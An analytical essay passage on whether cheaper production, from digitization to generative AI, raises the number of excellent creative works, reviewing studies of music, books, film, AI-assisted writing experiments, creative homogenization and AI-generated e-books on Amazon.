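In music, income fell at the same time. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) reports that worldwide recorded-music revenue fell by 70% after Napster appeared in 1999. That makes music a good test of displacement. If musicians and labels needed the lost money to make excellent records, they should have made fewer of them after 1999.

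### Which years produced the best music

Waldfogel tested this in a 2012 study of music since Napster. To measure critics' opinion, he used a regression to combine a few dozen retrospective lists, such as *Rolling Stone*'s 500 best albums of all time, into one index of how much acclaimed music each year produced. The index rises from 1960 to 1970 and then falls. It has a smaller peak in the mid-1990s, declines towards 1999, and stays flat after Napster.

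For the listeners' view he used a simple relation, which in outline is

log(share) = age effect + vintage effect

where "share" is the part of one year's airplay or sales that goes to music from one release year. The age effect captures people's declining interest in songs as they get older. Suppose four-year-old music made up 6% of airplay in 2004 and 8% in 2008. The songs were equally old, so the difference counts in favour of the 2004 vintage over the 2000 vintage. Waldfogel applied the method to US airplay from 2004 to 2008 and to the gold and platinum certificates that the record industry awards for sales of half a million and of a million or more. Both indices peak around 1970 and decline, as the critics' index does. Unlike the critics' index, both rise sharply after 1999. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016), in *Even the losers get lucky sometimes*, found a similar rise since 2000 in digital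 sales from the US, Canada and 15 European countries.

The critics' index comes closer than airplay to counting excellent albums. The share of airplay that goes to songs released in a given year can rise because the year produced more great songs or because it produced many more decent ones, each with a modest following. If the critics' index is right, the number of excellent albums held steady while releases tripled, so the share of albums that were excellent fell to about a third of its earlier level. The index may be too pessimistic, because critics can listen to only so many albums and probably miss good ones on obscure labels. Waldfogel concludes from it only that the collapse in revenue did not stop musicians from making records that critics admire.

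The listeners' indices cover less time than the rise suggests. The certificates end in the early 2000s, a few years after Napster. In the airplay data, even songs released in 2000 were at most eight years old, so nobody could yet know whether people would still play them thirty years after their release.

### The random long tail

Aguiar and Waldfogel argue that more releases bring more hits because labels, like everyone else, are bad at predicting which music will succeed. The screenwriter William Goldman said of Hollywood that "nobody knows anything", and only about one new film in ten makes back its costs.

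In their model, a label forecasts each song's revenue and releases the song if the forecast exceeds the cost. The forecast equals the true revenue plus an error. The following invented example has six songs, with figures in thousands of copies.

| Song | Label's forecast | Actual sales if released |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 |
| B | 80 | 100 |
| C | 50 | 10 |
| D | 40 | 80 |
| E | 30 | 5 |
| F | 20 | 5 |

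If a release must sell more than 60,000 copies to make a profit, the label releases A and B. When costs fall and 4,000 copies are enough, the other four songs come out too. Those four sell 100,000 copies in total, and D, which the label would have refused at the higher costs, sells far more than A. A label with perfect foresight would have released B and D first. The four later songs would then have sold 50,000 copies in total, and none would have sold nearly as many as B or D.

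Perfect foresight corresponds to the ordinary "long tail". An online shop serves customers better than a local one because it can stock every obscure title, though each extra title has few buyers. Aguiar and Waldfogel call the gain from songs like D the "random long tail".

Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated how much buyers liked each song from 2011 sales of digital singles in 17 countries. They then forecast the appeal of every new US song from things a label could know before release, including the artist's past sales, the genre and the label itself. The forecasts explained about 32% of the variation in how songs actually did. To simulate a world where releasing songs had stayed expensive, they removed the two thirds of 2011's new songs with the lowest forecasts and calculated how much consumer surplus buyers would have lost. For comparison, they repeated the calculation without the two thirds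 that actually sold least.

Deleting the songs with poor forecasts cost buyers $10.1 million, while deleting the poor sellers cost them $0.5 million, so the random long tail was worth almost 20 times as much as the ordinary one. This multiple depends little on how readily buyers are assumed to swap one song for another, but a great deal on how accurate the forecasts are. It falls to 13 when the forecasts are fitted to the 2011 songs themselves. It would be 7.6 if labels could explain 43% of the variation instead of 32%, and if they could explain all of it, the two long tails would be the same. The lower figures seem more believable than 20 because labels hear a song before they decide, and the statistical model's forecasts don't include what they learn from hearing it.

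Both dollar amounts are also small compared with the roughly $7 billion Americans spent on recorded music in 2011. The extra songs of that year were worth about 0.14% of that spending to them. Counting all the songs that cheap digital release had made possible since 2000 raises the gain to about $43 million, or 0.6%. One reason the gain is small is that buyers could also choose from more than two million older songs. The estimate supports the claim that gatekeepers turn away hits, but not the claim that these songs made listeners in 2011 much better off. However, it leaves out people who used free copies or went to concerts.

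If this mechanism is at work, works the old gatekeepers would have refused should also make up a growing share of the hits. Waldfogel counts albums from independent labels as refused works, reasoning that most artists would have signed with a major label if offered a contract. Independent labels' share of the top-selling albums rose from about 12% in 2000 to 35% in 2010. Independent films' share of cinema and DVD revenue rose from 20% to about 40% between 2000 and 2012.

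Some of that growth may not come from artists the majors refused. As the majors' revenue fell, a contract with one became less attractive, and a good band that would have signed in 1995 might have preferred an independent label in 2008. Its album would count as a hit made possible by digitization, although listeners would have had it anyway. The charts don't show how often this happened.

### Self-published books before 2022

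Books are a cleaner case, because piracy did much less damage to publishers than to record companies. Waldfogel and Reimers (2015) report in *Storming the gatekeepers* that the number of self-published titles rose by almost 300% from 2006 and overtook the number of traditionally published ones. To see whether readers wanted these books, they searched *USA Today*'s weekly list of the 150 bestselling books for titles that had started out self-published, including those that a publisher later took over. They found none before 2011. By mid-2012 such titles held about a tenth of the places on the list, and up to about 30% of those held by romances, a share that passed 40% by 2014.

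In the 2012 draft of *Storming the Gatekeepers*, Waldfogel and Reimers estimated sales title by title, and E. L. James's *Fifty Shades* trilogy makes up about 13.2 million of the roughly 17.4 million copies that formerly self-published bestsellers sold between 2010 and late 2012. Formerly self-published books had 19% of bestseller sales in 2012 with the trilogy and about 3% without it. A random long tail should produce this pattern, in which most attempts do modestly and one does enormously well. The estimate of what readers gained therefore depends heavily on a single author.

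*Fifty Shades* is also an awkward example of excellence. A reviewer at *The Atlantic Wire* called it a terrible book with two-dimensional characters. The crime novelist Sue Grafton compared self-publishing in general to a piano student who masters a beginner's book and wonders about Carnegie Hall. Optimists have better examples in *The Martian* and *Still Alice*, which their writers self-published because gatekeepers did not think them worth publishing. strategy+business' *Why the Digital Era Is a Boon for Pop Culture*, a review of Waldfogel's book on digitization, mentions both novels.

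Waldfogel and Reimers tried to measure merit using the 100 notable books that *The New York Times* names each year, about 40 of which usually appear on the *USA Today* bestseller list at some point. By a rough estimate, these books' share of bestseller sales fell from 13% in 2000 to 3% in 2011. They were not sure that the fall was more than noise and saw no evidence that self-publishing had coarsened reading. Nearly all of the fall came before self-published books reached the bestseller list in 2011, which supports their view of self-publishing. But their method measures what people buy, and because the *Times* always names 100 books, it cannot show whether the number of excellent books rose.

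Competition from self-publishing seems to have made publishers better at predicting demand. Peukert and Reimers (2018) studied more than 90,000 book licensing deals in *Digital Disintermediation and Efficiency in the Market for Ideas*. Once authors could credibly threaten to self-publish, they got better terms, and the payments publishers agreed in advance matched later demand more closely. If publishers forecast better, they reject fewer manuscripts that would have become hits, and the random long tail in books shrinks.

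### Films above a fixed bar

The film evidence comes closest to counting excellent works. *Cinematic Explosion* (Waldfogel, 2015) studied how cheaper film-making affected quality. The website Rotten Tomatoes scores each film by the percentage of critics who liked it, and Waldfogel reports in the 2017 overview that fewer than 40 films from 1993 scored 87 or higher. The yearly number averaged about 80 after 2000 and reached 100 in 2012. The threshold is the same every year, and no fixed-length list limits how many films can pass it.

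The number of feature films made in the US rose about sixfold between 1990 and 2010. If output and acclaim grew at those rates, the number of excellent films more than doubled while their share fell by perhaps half, as the printing-press argument predicts. MPR News' *Are movies getting better?* (2019) names some of the films that came with the increase, such as *Father of the Year* and *Speed Kills*, which both scored 0%. But many of the new films hardly reached anyone. The number available in cinemas or through services such as Netflix and iTunes rose more slowly, at least doubling between 2000 and 2010, so the share of excellent films among those people could watch may have held up better.

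The 100th-best film of 1998, a remake of *Psycho*, scored 38%, while the 100th-best film of 2018, *24 Frames*, scored 94%, according to WFDD's *Are movies getting better*.

I would not take a jump from 38 to 94 at face value.

The score is the proportion of favourable reviews, so a film that every critic mildly likes gets 100%. Small films often have few reviews, which makes their scores more subject to luck. If three quarters of all critics would like a film, it has about a 24% chance of scoring 87 or higher with ten reviews, but less than a 1% chance with a hundred. As more films with few reviews come out, more of them will score 87 or higher by luck, unless the count leaves them out. Some of the rise is probably real, but how much is uncertain.

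The evidence from television is similar. Waldfogel looked at viewers' ratings on the film and television database IMDb for 13,439 US series that premiered between 1970 and 2015. The ratings spread out over time, and those of the 25 best new series of each year rose sharply. Professional critics' scores for the top 25 also rose between 2000 and 2015. Cheap production helps most when the spread is wider. Viewers' ratings have the same weakness as film scores, though, since a series with few votes can more easily get an extreme rating.

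### Popular, good or merely findable

Most of the evidence that music and books improved after digitization comes from what people bought or played, and a skeptic can say that this measures popularity rather than quality. Waldfogel's main reply is that critics also see improvement in film and television. For music, he adds that the sales certificates cover four decades of buying, so no single generation's taste decides which years' music looks good. This addresses the tendency of each decade to overrate its own music, but it doesn't answer the skeptic where sales and critics disagree. Listeners preferred the music of the 2000s to that of the late 1990s, while critics rated the two about equally.

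People also have to find the good work, and Waldfogel argues that this may have become easier. A radio station with 100,000 listeners that tests a song by playing it ten times uses a million listens, while a streaming site can test the song on a few people at a time. Readers also have more reviews to consult. Newspapers and trade magazines published about 50,000 book reviews a year around 2010, and by 2012 the readers' site Goodreads had 10 million reviews of 700,000 titles. Hviid, Jacques and Izquierdo Sanches, however, think self-publishing may have replaced a shortage of books with a market in which buyers cannot tell which books are good, as Akerlof described for used cars.

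### Did popular music narrow?

Another worry is that the extra music all sounds alike. *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (Serrà, Corral, Boguñá and colleagues, 2012) analysed more than 460,000 recordings from 1955 to 2010. It found that the transitions between combinations of notes became less varied over that period, that the variety of timbre (the tone colour of the sound) had declined since the mid-1960s, and that recordings had become louder. If new songs resemble one another more, a tripling of releases less than triples the number of distinct attempts.

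*The Evolution of Popular Music* (Mauch, MacCallum, Levy and colleagues, 2015) analysed 30-second clips of about 17,000 songs that reached the main US singles chart between 1960 and 2010, and found no steady homogenization. Diversity fell to a low point in the mid-1980s and then recovered. The charts changed unusually fast around 1964, 1983 and 1991, and rap arrived during the last of these changes.

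The studies measure different things, so both may be right. The charts can take in new styles while the typical recording draws on a smaller range of sounds. Digitization is an unlikely cause of either result, because the narrowing of timbre began some 35 years before Napster and the charts were least varied more than a decade before it. Neither study separates out self-released music, where a flood of similar amateur songs would show up. Sameness of sound is also only loosely related to quality, since many excellent blues songs share the same twelve-bar form.

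### How far this precedent carries over to AI

Digitization is a better precedent for generative AI than the printing press. Digital tools, like AI tools now, made it cheap to try out new work on the public and let newcomers bypass gatekeepers, whereas the press made copies cheap. The scale is also similar. New music releases tripled in eight years, and Amazon's e-book releases later tripled in about three. Musicians kept making records that critics admired even though the music industry had lost most of its income.

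But digitization did not reduce the work of composing. Waldfogel and Reimers included this work when they estimated what the extra books cost society. They allowed six months of full-time work for each book, taking Stephen King, who publishes about two novels a year, as an upper limit on how fast people write. The writing time for 75,000 additional titles a year is worth about $544 million at the federal minimum wage and about $2 billion at the average hourly wage. Authors who spent six months on a book had presumably decided that their idea deserved it. AI reduces the time needed, and so weakens this selection of ideas.

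Fortunate timing may also have contributed to the boom. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Waldfogel suggested that many of the new books had been sitting in drawers, so the supply might be temporarily high, and that television was benefiting from a spending war in which Netflix alone paid about $6 billion a year for content. Writers who use AI to finish old manuscripts could produce a similar temporary increase, but a program that writes new ones on request doesn't depend on a backlog.

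The largest difference concerns unpredictability, on which the random long tail depends. Labels refused thousands of artists, each with their own ear and history, and could not tell which of them would succeed. Reimers and Waldfogel raise the possibility that AI may widen the range of work by giving writing ability to people who lack it and by helping skilled writers too. But AI may also narrow that range. If ten thousand users ask the same program for a sad song about the end of summer and keep the first result, the songs are likely to be competent and much alike, and anyone who has heard twenty can guess fairly well how good the next will be.

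## Controlled experiments: what AI does to the average, the spread and the best work

Experiments can directly test whether AI widens or narrows the range of creative work because researchers randomly assign which writers use it, rather than letting those who like the tool choose it.

### Average quality

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser report one of the best-known early experiments. They recruited 293 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each wrote an eight-sentence adventure story for readers aged about 15 to 24, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote unaided. A second could press a button to get a three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and a third could get up to five ideas. Nobody could paste an idea into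 their story or change the model's instructions. Another 600 people each rated about six stories on nine-point scales, without knowing which writers had help.

Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for "usefulness", meaning how well the story suited its audience and how likely a publisher was to develop it into a book. Those gains are 0.31 and 0.45 of a point on the nine-point scale. Raters also found the stories better written and more enjoyable, though not funnier. Writers who had help did not rate their own stories any higher than unaided writers rated theirs.

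Writers who scored low on a creativity test gained most from AI. The test, taken before writing, asked them to list ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. For low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and the rating for how well they were written by up to 26.6%. For high scorers, AI made almost no difference. With five ideas available, the two groups wrote stories that readers rated about equally.

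Like the smoothing tool that raises the average and cuts the number of excellent works, AI ideas narrowed the gap between writers, but they did so by improving the weaker writers' stories without making the stronger writers' stories worse. Suppose that half of 1,000 writers are one standard deviation better than the other half, and that an excellent story is two standard deviations above the stronger half's average. Without AI, about 12 of the 1,000 stories are excellent, nearly all by the stronger writers. If AI raises the weaker half to the same level, the number rises to about 23, even though the overall spread has shrunk. If AI also makes the weaker writers' stories vary a fifth less, the number is about 14. It falls to about 6 only if the stronger writers' stories vary a fifth less too.

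Doshi and Hauser found no sign that AI ideas made the best stories better than what creative people write on their own. But each group had only about 100 stories, so the top 1% was a single story, and their experiment could hardly have detected a change there.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. In the table, a positive number favours AI.

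| Group or task | People with AI, compared with people without | AI alone, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.27 | −0.05 |
| Creative writing | +0.05 | −0.72 |
| Ideas for products | +0.74 | not reported |
| Unusual uses for an object | not reported | +0.86 |
| Laypeople | +0.65 | +0.92 |
| Academics | −0.06 | −0.22 |

Across all the studies, AI helped people a little, and AI working alone did about as well as people. In creative writing, the task closest to making books, help from AI made no detectable difference and AI alone did clearly worse than people. These are averages over very different experiments, and the comparison of AI with people is less reliable than its sample size suggests. One study with 467 participants supplied 52 of the 100 results in that comparison. When Holzner and colleagues corrected for results that seemed to be missing from the literature,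 the estimated difference changed from −0.05 to +0.36 in AI's favour. About half of all the results came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers have long since replaced.

The number of excellent works depends on the spread of quality as well as the average. If the average story improved by 0.27 standard deviations and the spread stayed the same, the number of stories good enough for the old top 1% would double, from ten per thousand to twenty. If the spread also shrank by 12%, the number would stay at ten. Holzner and colleagues combined results on average creativity and on the variety of ideas, but not on the spread of quality, so their findings are consistent with either more excellent work or less.

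### How alike the results are

Doshi and Hauser converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compared it with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. Stories by writers with access to AI ideas were more alike than unaided ones, by about a tenth of the range of similarity among the unaided stories. These writers had stayed close to the ideas GPT-4 gave them. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI but writers as a group produce a narrower range of stories.

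Stories with similar content can differ widely in quality. For example, two stories about a treasure map can have nearly the same embedding even if one is far better. But a set of near-copies does amount to fewer separate attempts than the same number of distinct stories.

The similarity may have arisen because everyone in the experiment used the same model. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, checked this by giving 22 chatbots and 102 people three standard creativity tests. In one, they listed creative uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. In another, they started from a word such as "candle" and kept writing the next word that came to mind. In the third, they listed ten unrelated words. To measure variety, Wenger and Kenett used only seven of the chatbots, each from a different developer, and calculated how far apart their answers were,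 from 0 for identical to about 1 for unrelated.

| Test | Originality: chatbots | Originality: people | Variety: chatbots | Variety: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chain of words | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

A single chatbot was about as original as a single person, but the seven chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. Switching to another developer's chatbot therefore brings little variety. Five versions of Meta's Llama were about as alike as chatbots from separate companies. Part of the gap between chatbots and people came from the style of the answers, but a gap remained when Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word answers (variety scores were 0.71 for chatbots and 0.85 for people).

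When Wenger and Kenett told the chatbots to be as bold as possible and promised $200 for the highest score, variety on the uses test rose from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the 0.74 for people. It rose slightly, to 0.49, even when they told the chatbots to be bland and soulless. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that Wenger and Kenett also tried settings that make a chatbot's output more random, and got nonsense.

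More recent studies have found the same pattern. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) combines four earlier studies of ideas for products and businesses. The AI ideas were less varied than the human ones in all five datasets, by amounts ranging from small to enormous. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts designed to steer models away from their usual answers. The prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from different companies still produced similar solutions, most of them digital. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) also found repetition in the image generator GPT-Image-2. Three requests to depict marriage produced wedding rings and hearts, and three requests to depict freedom produced open arms or released birds. Another model's pictures showed that other depictions were possible. Giving users several AI assistants with different invented personalities is a partial remedy, according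 to *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025).

People who work with AI also produce work that is more alike. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people using AI with people working alone. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), put the increase in similarity at 0.33 standard deviations. Holzner and colleagues had estimated the loss of variety at 0.86, but from only six results, so the smaller figure is probably closer to the truth. The effect was stronger when people were solving a specific problem, such as improving public transport, than when they could answer almost anything.

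Dolan explains that some of those studies took place outside the laboratory, comparing essays and artworks published before and after AI tools became common. They found a small but statistically significant fall in variety, though AI may not be the only cause. A few experiments also found that people's ideas stayed more alike on a later task without AI. This would fit Farrell's suspicion that relying on the models changes what people learn, but de Rooij and Biskjaer call the evidence preliminary. They also had too few studies of music to draw conclusions about it.

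### Image systems left to run on their own

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, removed people from the process. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a text prompt, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and Stable Diffusion XL made a new picture from that description. The two models repeated this for 100 rounds. The researchers began with 100 prompts that a search program had made as different from one another as it could, and ran each prompt at seven levels of randomness, for 700 runs.

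One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents for a fragile peace deal. The picture became people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room. Nearly all the runs ended in scenes like this, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, cities at night and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues sorted the endings into 12 groups and called the result "visual elevator music".

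The number 12 is rough. Hintze and colleagues used a standard rule of thumb to choose the number of groups. It gave 12 for all seven levels of randomness together but between 14 and 20 for a single level, even though the full set cannot contain fewer kinds of picture than one part of it. The drift is clear enough, and it appeared again when they tried four image generators with four captioning models. The captioning model affected how far the content shifted at each step much more than the image generator did.

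In each round of the loop, a 50-word caption leaves out most of the picture, and the image generator fills the gaps with whatever is most typical. This is not model collapse, because neither model was retrained. Hintze and colleagues point out that people do something similar. In experiments that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described in 1932, people who passed a story along a chain from memory gradually changed it into something more familiar.

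Ahmed Elgammal, a computer scientist who directs an art and AI laboratory at Rutgers University, accepts that hardly anyone uses AI in this way. In *Visual elevator music* (Elgammal, 2026), he treats the loop as a test of what the systems preserve when nobody intervenes, which seems right. But he also concludes that cultural stagnation is "already happening", which an experiment without people cannot show. The loop leaves out the kind of human selection Bennett Miller did when he sifted generated images for a gallery.

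### Blind comparisons with expert writers

Most of these experiments compare AI with ordinary people. The number of excellent works depends more on how AI compares with good writers, and on how good readers judge the results. AI did badly in early comparisons of this kind. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which professional writers applied a set of creativity tests to stories. The AI stories passed only a tenth to a third as many tests as stories by successful professional authors.

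In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared AI models with human writers. They paid 28 writers from leading American master's programs in creative writing $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers received twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the new passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

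Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors by training it further on each author's complete books. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the passage. They did not train it on the passages that the writers had to imitate. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. No writer judged their own work.

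| Judges | Chose the AI passage when the AI had only instructions | Chose the AI passage after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | about 57% | 70% |

The fine-tuned figures are Chakrabarty and colleagues' own estimates. The others follow from the odds ratios they report, 0.13 for trained writers and 1.82 for general readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives somewhat sharper figures for the experts, who preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases when the AI had only instructions, and the AI passage in 62% after fine-tuning. This should not count as independent confirmation, because the design is the same, down to the 28 writers and the 50 authors. In interviews afterwards, the writers described something like an identity crisis on learning that they had preferred the AI's prose.

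Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing habits that trained readers dislike, above all clichés. It also made the text very hard to detect as AI-written. Pangram flagged 97% of the passages that the models wrote from instructions alone, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. A study of the book market that relies on Pangram would therefore count most books written by fine-tuned models as human. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, whereas the trained writers would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the work of turning raw passages into a novel.

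This is the strongest evidence that AI can produce prose that expert readers admire, but it does not show that AI matches the best writers. The judges compared AI passages with short imitations that Chakrabarty and colleagues had asked talented early-career writers to produce, not with passages by Han Kang herself. The fine-tuned model had also trained on an author's entire work, while the human writers had only twenty sample passages from it. Trained writers might do better against the model in their own style.

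### What ordinary readers prefer

General readers chose the AI passages more often than the trained writers did, and several popular tests have had similar results. In a New York Times quiz in March 2026, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. But the quiz is weak evidence about excellence. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that the Times had Claude choose an existing piece of strong writing and then write its own version, and that some of the human pieces were not especially good.

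Researchers at Villanova University published an experiment with short stories in August 2026. They tested three stories by human authors and three that AI had generated from them on 1,682 readers, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). Readers found the AI stories more engaging, but they valued a story more when they thought a person had written it, as CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026) explains. Readers could not reliably tell which stories were which, according to dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). The ratings of these six stories are precise because there were so many readers, but three human stories aren't representative of fiction. The AI versions also started from plots that people had invented.

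*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) tested longer texts. Keen readers of fiction compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from books. When they read closely, they preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 choices, or 68%. Translation is easier than writing a novel, because the author has already decided what happens.

Preferences like these are a poor guide to which works are excellent. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, general readers agreed with one another barely more than chance about which of two passages was better written, while the trained writers agreed moderately. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes a study in which non-experts rated poems by GPT-3.5 above poems by canonical poets for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. It seems likelier that a quick first reading favors poems that are easy to follow than that the canonical poets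 are overrated, and the same bias would affect ratings of short stories.

### Is AI writing an average of other people's choices?

The first half of Chiang's argument, that a program averages other writers' choices, describes chatbots given ordinary prompts fairly well. Their answers tend to be alike, and trained writers dislike the clichés in their prose. But the models do vary, as Bauman said. In Wenger and Kenett's tests, two chatbots' answers differed 62% to 81% as much as two people's did.

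An average of choices also need not be of average quality, as Farrell's chess model showed. General readers preferred AI prose written from instructions alone to the work of trained writers. Chiang complained that such choices are uninteresting, and how interesting a choice seems depends partly on how often the reader has seen it before. Doshi and Hauser's raters read about six stories each, and someone who had read two hundred of the same kind might have rated the last one much lower.

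The fine-tuned models fit the other half of Chiang's argument, since Chakrabarty and colleagues built each one to imitate a single writer. Their passages were derivative by design, yet trained writers preferred them to human imitations. This counts against the idea that a program's word choices must be dull. But the instructions described in detail what happens in each scene, and those details came from a passage by the real author. The experiment shows that a model can write good sentences for a scene that an acclaimed novelist thought worth writing, but not that it can think of such a scene.

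### What experiments leave out

The tasks are too short to test whether a writer can sustain a plot or a character: eight sentences, 450 words or a list of uses for a fork. *The AI Fiction Paradox* includes early results from research on complete AI-generated novels, in which the same model wrote markedly different fiction depending on how people accessed it, what they asked for and how they organised the work. An experiment on "AI writing" therefore tests one way of using one model. Doshi and Hauser's writers could not steer GPT-4 at all, so a skilled user who could steer it might gain more than they did.

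The models are also old by now. Chakrabarty and colleagues used models from 2024, and trained writers might judge newer models' prose from simple instructions differently. The fine-tuning result suggests that much of what expert readers disliked could be fixed. The tests of variety are less encouraging, since GPT-Image-2 still produces repetitive images and models from different companies still produce similar ideas.

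Most participants are paid members of the public, and some may use AI when they are not supposed to. Doshi and Hauser dropped three writers in the unaided group who admitted doing so. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of their 114 recruits for answering suspiciously fast or failing attention checks. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) recorded keystrokes and attempts to paste text. Secret AI use in the unaided group makes its results more like those of the AI group, so experiments may understate the effect of AI.

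Blind tests also remove information that buyers often have. People judge the same piece of writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they believe AI helped write it, according to the University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026). Blind tests are therefore closer to a market in which nobody labels AI work.

Experiments usually ask each person for one piece and rate all of them, whereas a person with an AI tool can make many drafts and publish only the best. Suppose AI drafts are one standard deviation worse than human stories on average, with the same spread, and a user makes 20 and picks the best. That draft will be about 0.9 standard deviations better than the average human story. If all the drafts share half the variance because the same model wrote them, the advantage falls to 0.3. Both figures assume the user can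 tell which draft is best. Doshi and Hauser found that writers were generally poor judges of their own stories, so readers may have to do the sorting.

The largest omission from these experiments is any change in the number of writers. Everyone in an experiment has agreed to write, and gets paid whether or not anybody would buy the story. Doshi and Hauser's less creative writers may resemble people who publish a first book because AI makes it easy. But no participant had to decide whether a book was worth the effort, or whether to give up after losing readers to cheaper work.

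## Books on Amazon since 2022

Two research teams have used sales and ratings data to study what authors and readers on Amazon did after ChatGPT appeared. Reimers and Waldfogel studied e-books of every kind and concluded that readers gained a little from the AI-made ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues tracked the daily sales of self-published novels and concluded that a typical novel now earns less, even if its author used no AI.

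### How much of the growth is AI text

Reimers and Waldfogel searched Amazon month by month for new English-language e-books in each of its 30 categories and counted about ten million releases between 2020 and 2025. They drew 160 books at random from each category and month, about 331,000 in total, and weighted them to represent the ten million. A separate "census" lists all 479,650 books released from 2008 to 2025 in eight narrow subcategories, such as world history and sports biography, which lets them follow authors from one book to the next.

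They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books from the random sample and 9,120 from the census through Pangram. They counted a book as AI if Pangram flagged any part of its preview. Only about 5% of previews were mixed, and the rest were entirely human or entirely AI. The last two columns below are calculated from their totals and percentages.

| Year | New e-books | Share with AI text | Books with AI text | Books without |
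|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | about 0% | about 0 | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 0.41 million | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 0.62 million | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.62 million | 1.45 million |

Monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, which is the figure most reports mention. Annual releases grew 2.4-fold, and books with AI text account for about nine tenths of that increase.

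Amazon told the *New York Times* that its internal figures do not show growth on this scale, but would not share them, according to FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026). Reimers and Waldfogel's searches presumably miss older books that authors have since withdrawn, which would exaggerate the increase. But the monthly counts are roughly level from 2020 to mid-2022, so withdrawals cannot explain much of it. Growth has been slower among books with ISBNs. Publishers Weekly's *Book Output Topped 4 Million in 2025* (2026) reports that self-published titles rose by 43.5% between 2022 and 2025, and traditionally published titles by 10%.

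The growth also varied widely by category. There were nine times as many travel books in the busiest month of 2025 as in the busiest month of 2022, and five times as many self-help books, while books on education did not increase. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data, travel and computing have the highest AI shares of the 30 categories, and romance has one of the lowest. They had expected romance to attract the most AI text, and The Week's *When bots write books* reports, contrary to their data, that it did.

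### The middle improved and the top did not

Reimers and Waldfogel judged books by their number of ratings, adjusted for how long each book had been out. They found that the average was stable for books released from 2020 to early 2022 and then fell. It fell further in the quarter of categories where releases grew fastest than in the others. They also related ratings to the number of releases in every category and month, and found that when a category's releases doubled, its typical new book had about 35% fewer ratings.

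In all three comparisons, the book at a given rank improved. When releases doubled, it had about three times as many ratings. That figure is shaky because it depends on the expected ratings assigned to unrated books, which make up just over half the sample. Without those books, the gain is about 59%.

In Reimers and Waldfogel's January version, extra releases made no detectable difference to the 100 most popular books in a category and month, while the next thousand improved. The May revision reports the same for the top 200, but this may not be a new finding, because the revision groups ranks into bands of 200 rather than 100.

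The top 100 books across all 30 categories come to 36,000 a year, or 2.8% of the releases of 2022. If the number of books that popular stayed the same, they were 1.2% of the releases of 2025. The average fell, the middle ranks improved and the top did not change, which is roughly what should happen if many weaker books were added while existing authors carried on as before.

The books in the improved middle ranks are modest successes. The January version estimates that the 100th-ranked new book in a category and month sells about 2,300 copies in five years, and the 1,000th about 400. A few big sellers raise those averages a lot, and the median book sells 686 copies at rank 100 and 57 at rank 1,000.

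A change among the very best-selling books would be hard to see in these data. The top 1% of an average category in 2022 was about 36 books a month, well inside the first band. By late 2025 an average category had about 10,000 releases a month, so a random sample of 160 would include only one or two of its top 100. Pooling many categories and months helps, and in January Reimers and Waldfogel also sampled books around chosen ranks, such as the 100th and 200th, and got very similar results. They could still have missed a modest gain or loss among the top few dozen books.

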